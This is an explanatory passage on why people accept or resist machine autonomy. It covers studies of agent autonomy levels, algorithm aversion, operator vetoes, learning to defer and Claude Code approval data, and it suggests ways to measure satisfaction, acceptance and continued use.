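A machine that acts on its own can become harder to follow, and this can bother people even if it makes no mistakes. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012), in *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, had 24 students work with a software agent in a simulated nine-room building. The student and the agent each moved a figure between rooms to collect coloured blocks and deliver them in a set order. They could not see each other, and each saw only the blocks in the room they were in. The agent made no errors in its tasks and reported only that a task was complete.

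Each student worked with the agent at four levels of autonomy:

1. The student ordered every step, such as going to a room, entering it and picking up a block.
2. The student gave slightly larger orders, such as going to a room and entering it.
3. The student told the agent which colour to find or deliver, and the agent chose where to look.
4. The student told the agent to achieve the goal, and the agent decided everything else.

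Students found the agent less demanding to manage as its autonomy increased, but found it harder to tell what it was doing and what it would do next. They significantly preferred the third level, and 63% said the team had performed best at that level, compared with 17% for the fourth. Their reasons included being able to anticipate the agent, and one student described it as "automatic, but still have control". Some called the third-level agent the cleverest, although the fourth-level agent could do more.

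Johnson and colleagues also expected performance to drop at the highest level, but the evidence is mixed. Completion times did not differ significantly. They note that the fourth level was not the fastest for 83% of students, but with four levels, chance alone would give 75%. However, the two players more often carried the same colour at once at this level, and the agent blocked the student's way far more often. The students may therefore have disliked real coordination problems as well as the lack of information.

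The experiment cannot separate the effects of information and control either, because students lost both as autonomy increased. To test the effect of opacity in the drone task, researchers could keep the takeovers the same and change only what participants see. One group would see the original display, which shows who decides, and another would also see which adviser the system is following and that adviser's recent record. Higher ratings in the second group would suggest that opacity lowers ratings, because both groups would have the same control.

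### Harsher judgement of machine errors

People may forgive a mistake in themselves or a colleague that they would hold against a machine. The students in van Maanen's pattern-learning experiment showed signs of this when they explained the aid's mistakes and their own. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had seen an algorithm make forecasts became less likely to choose it over a human forecaster, even if they had seen it do better than the human.

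An error is evidence about an adviser's reliability, so users should lower their trust in a machine or person that makes one. Losing trust in a machine is unfair only when the same error by a person would reduce trust less and what the error reveals doesn't justify the difference. Some difference can be sensible, because a machine that misreads one camouflaged tank may misread all of them.

Researchers could test this by giving all participants the same takeovers, with the same errors, and telling some that software was responsible and others that a human supervisor was. Lower ratings for the software would show that participants held it to a harsher standard. If both groups were equally unhappy, the cause would more likely be the loss of control or the errors.

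Not every reluctance to hand over control needs this explanation. Johnson's participants worked with an agent that carried out its tasks perfectly, and Bobadilla-Suarez's saw no mistakes while they were delegating, yet both groups held back from the highest degree of machine control. In the drone trial, participants both saw errors and lost control, so several reasons could have combined to make them reluctant.

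### Reasonable and costly resistance

It is reasonable to resist machine autonomy when the system decides no better than the person in the cases it takes over. By that standard, participants in the drone trial had no proven reason to welcome adaptive autonomy, so it would have been a mistake to treat their low ratings as a prejudice to overcome.

If operators can veto takeovers, a builder can measure what their resistance is worth. Suppose two operators each face 100 cases in which they disagree with the system and exactly one side is right. The system is right in 60 cases and the operator in 40:

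| | Vetoes when the operator is right | Vetoes when the system is right | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vetoes | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Operator A | 30 | 15 | 75 |
| Operator B | 30 | 50 | 40 |

Operator A's resistance gains 15 correct answers and operator B's loses 20, yet both might rate the system 2 out of 5. Vetoes help as long as the operator is right in more than half of them, so many vetoes can be correct even when the system is better overall.

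Resisting machine autonomy can be rational even when it leads to a worse outcome. Bobadilla-Suarez's participants spent their own money to keep control, apparently knowingly, and one could see this as buying something they enjoyed. But when a doctor rejects a better diagnosis for the satisfaction of deciding, the patient bears the consequences. The weight that the wish to decide deserves therefore depends on who is worse off as a result, which satisfaction ratings don't measure.

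### When people accept more machine control

Two lines of evidence suggest that people do not object to machine control as such. The first comes from Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), *Human-AI Collaboration*, in which 196 people recruited online sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as airplane, bear and boat. Using learning to defer, an AI assigned them the images that people were more likely than it was to classify correctly.

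One group received only images that the AI had selected, and knew it. A second group received the same kind of images without knowing that an AI had selected them. A third received randomly drawn images. Both groups with selected images performed better than the third and were more satisfied with the task. People and AI together also performed better than either could alone. The researchers found no difference between people who knew about the AI's role and people who didn't.

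Hemmer and colleagues attribute the improvement to greater self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can do the task. That is plausible, since the AI passes on images that people handle comparatively well. However, the experiment varied the images and not self-efficacy, so it can't establish that greater self-efficacy caused the satisfaction.

The result partly addresses a concern about Fügener's experiments, in which people classified every picture and never had an AI choose their work. Hemmer's participants classified only the images selected for them and did not mind. But the AI in Hemmer's experiment gave people decisions to make, while the drone system took decisions away from its users. None of Hemmer's participants saw a machine replace an answer they had given. The measures also differ, because Hemmer's participants rated the task and the drone trial's participants rated the support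 system.

The second line of evidence comes from people who use AI agents in their daily work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed the use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which can edit files and run commands. By default at the time, users had to approve each action, but they could switch on automatic approval. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with around 750 sessions.

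Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic suggests that they had stopped approving every step in advance and instead let the agent work, stepping in when something needed correcting. The company used its model to classify the reasons for interruptions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and in another 7% of cases they wanted to take the next step themselves.

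These figures do not show that experience makes people more willing to give up control. The analysis covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025 and was published in February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been keener on automation from the start, and people who disliked the agent had probably stopped using it long before reaching 750 sessions. The agent also improved during the period, and some users may have taken a while to find the setting.

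The users were also in a very different position from the drone trial's participants. They had given the agent its goal, chose its level of autonomy, and could take back control at any moment. The agent saved them hours of work, whereas the drone system took over only after participants had done nearly all of theirs. People's willingness to delegate a task is weak evidence that they would tolerate a machine overruling a judgement they had already made.

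Later in 2026, Anthropic made automatic approval the default on several Claude Code subscription plans. According to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users had been approving 97% of the agent's requests, which Anthropic took as a sign that manual review can become a habit. After the change, a high rate of automatic approval on those plans could mean that people wanted it or that they had never changed the setting.

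### Giving people some control back

A veto lets the person make the final decision, but the drone trial can't show whether that makes takeovers more acceptable, because its middle level required participants to confirm their own choice and their single rating covered all three levels together. The approval rate for Claude Code suggests that a veto may also be a limited safeguard. Most of the requests were probably for routine and safe actions, but people who approve nearly everything may stop looking closely. A veto is more likely to catch errors if the system rarely asks for approval and gives the person a reason to look closely when it does.

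**User-set autonomy**, often called adaptable automation, lets the person choose how much the machine does, whereas adaptive automation leaves that choice to the system. In 2022 Gloria Calhoun argued for user-set autonomy in a review called *Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation*. In a chapter on naval work in van Maanen's thesis, Bosse, van Doesburg, van Maanen and Treur argue instead that the system should divide up tasks, because an officer in an alarming situation has no time to think about it.

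People may also choose a poor level of autonomy. Bobadilla-Suarez's participants kept far too many decisions even when they could see the algorithm's success rate, and Fügener's could not tell which pictures to hand over. In both experiments, letting users set the level of autonomy would have missed much of the possible gain. For work with busy periods, operators could instead set limits beforehand, when they have time to think, and let the system decide within them. For example, an operator might allow takeovers only for areas with many objects, or no more than ten in a session.

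In a simple comparison of adaptive and adaptable systems, people who set the level of autonomy themselves would probably also get fewer takeovers by the machine, so the effect of choosing would be mixed with the effect of less machine control. Researchers can separate the two by pairing participants, so that one sets the level freely and the other receives the same sequence of levels without choosing it. Both then experience the same amount of machine control, and a difference in satisfaction would come largely from the choice. Some of the difference could also come from timing, because the levels would suit the first person's needs better than the second's.

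**Letting people make small changes to the machine's output** has the best experimental support of these remedies. In 2018 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let people choose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm. People were much more likely to choose the algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, and they did better as a result. The size of the allowed adjustment made little difference. People who could adjust the forecasts were also more satisfied with the process and more likely to choose an algorithm again.

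This suggests that people want some control more than they want a lot of it. That helps builders, because a tight limit on changes also limits the damage those changes can do. However, the experiments involved numerical forecasts that people had chosen to use, and a drone operator can't adjust a decision to attack by 5%. One equivalent would be a fixed number of overrides. If operators could reverse five of 40 takeovers, they could lose at most five correct answers. It is unclear whether five overrides would satisfy people as well as a small adjustment did.

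**Explained takeovers** would show people why the system is taking over. For example, it could display "Using the aid's answer: right in 9 of the last 10 areas, compared with 6 for you." Indirect evidence is encouraging. Johnson's students valued being able to anticipate the agent, and in the Australian study of uncrewed vehicles, more transparent advice increased both trust and accuracy. But people in those studies still made their own decisions, and an explanation may do less for someone who can't act on it. It could even annoy them more if it shows that the system is about to make a mistake they can't stop. A test should therefore include explanations with and without a veto, and check whether people stop more of the wrong takeovers or only feel better about takeovers in general.

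### Measuring satisfaction, acceptance and continued use

The drone trial's single question could not show whether people would have let the system decide or used it again. These can come apart. A nurse may dislike an alarm system, accept its decisions because they are usually right, and stop using it as soon as the hospital allows. A builder should measure each separately:

| | What to measure | What can distort it |
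|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Ratings after every session, including one without support | The person's score, or comparison with the previous session |
| Acceptance | How often the person lets a takeover stand when they could stop it | Habit, time pressure or not noticing |
| Continued use | Whether the person switches the support on later, when free to choose | Default settings, workplace rules or the loss of users who quit |

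Satisfaction surveys should ask people to rate the system, the task and their own performance separately, because a bad score can lower all three ratings. Asking people to explain their ratings also helps, as the short answers from Johnson's students did. But people may not know why they dislike something, so their explanations are best treated as ideas to test.

Different attitudes towards machine control also need separate questions. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey about AI agents in everyday life and work, asks people how much of a task they would want an AI to do if it could do the whole task. Separate questions cover how much they would trust an AI agent, a human worker and a human-AI team with the task, and how far the AI should take the lead in such a team. Someone who trusts the AI completely but wants it to do only half the work probably values doing the rest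 themselves. Someone who wants little help and doesn't trust the AI much may change their mind if it proves reliable.

As with arrows, a builder should separately count how often operators accept right and wrong takeovers, since an operator who lets 95% of both stand is probably not checking. Where the system's choice stands unless the operator acts, an operator who does nothing may agree or may not be paying attention. Asking "Did you agree with this decision?" after a sample of takeovers would distinguish the two.

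People's choices are better evidence of whether they will keep using a system than their stated intentions. The students in Johnson's study ranked the agents by how much they would like to play with them again, but they gave up nothing by stating a preference. The drone trial could have ended with a fourth paid session in which participants chose between no support, graphical advice and adaptive autonomy. Researchers could also put a price on the choice, as Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues did, by offering a small bonus for accepting the support a participant liked less. The size of the bonus needed would show whether the dislike was mild or strong.

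Workplace measurements should run for weeks and include everyone who started using the system. If 100 operators try a system, 40 quit and the other 60 rate it 4 out of 5, the average of 4 describes only the people who liked it enough to stay. New users should also have to choose a setting at the start, so that the figures don't just reflect a default.
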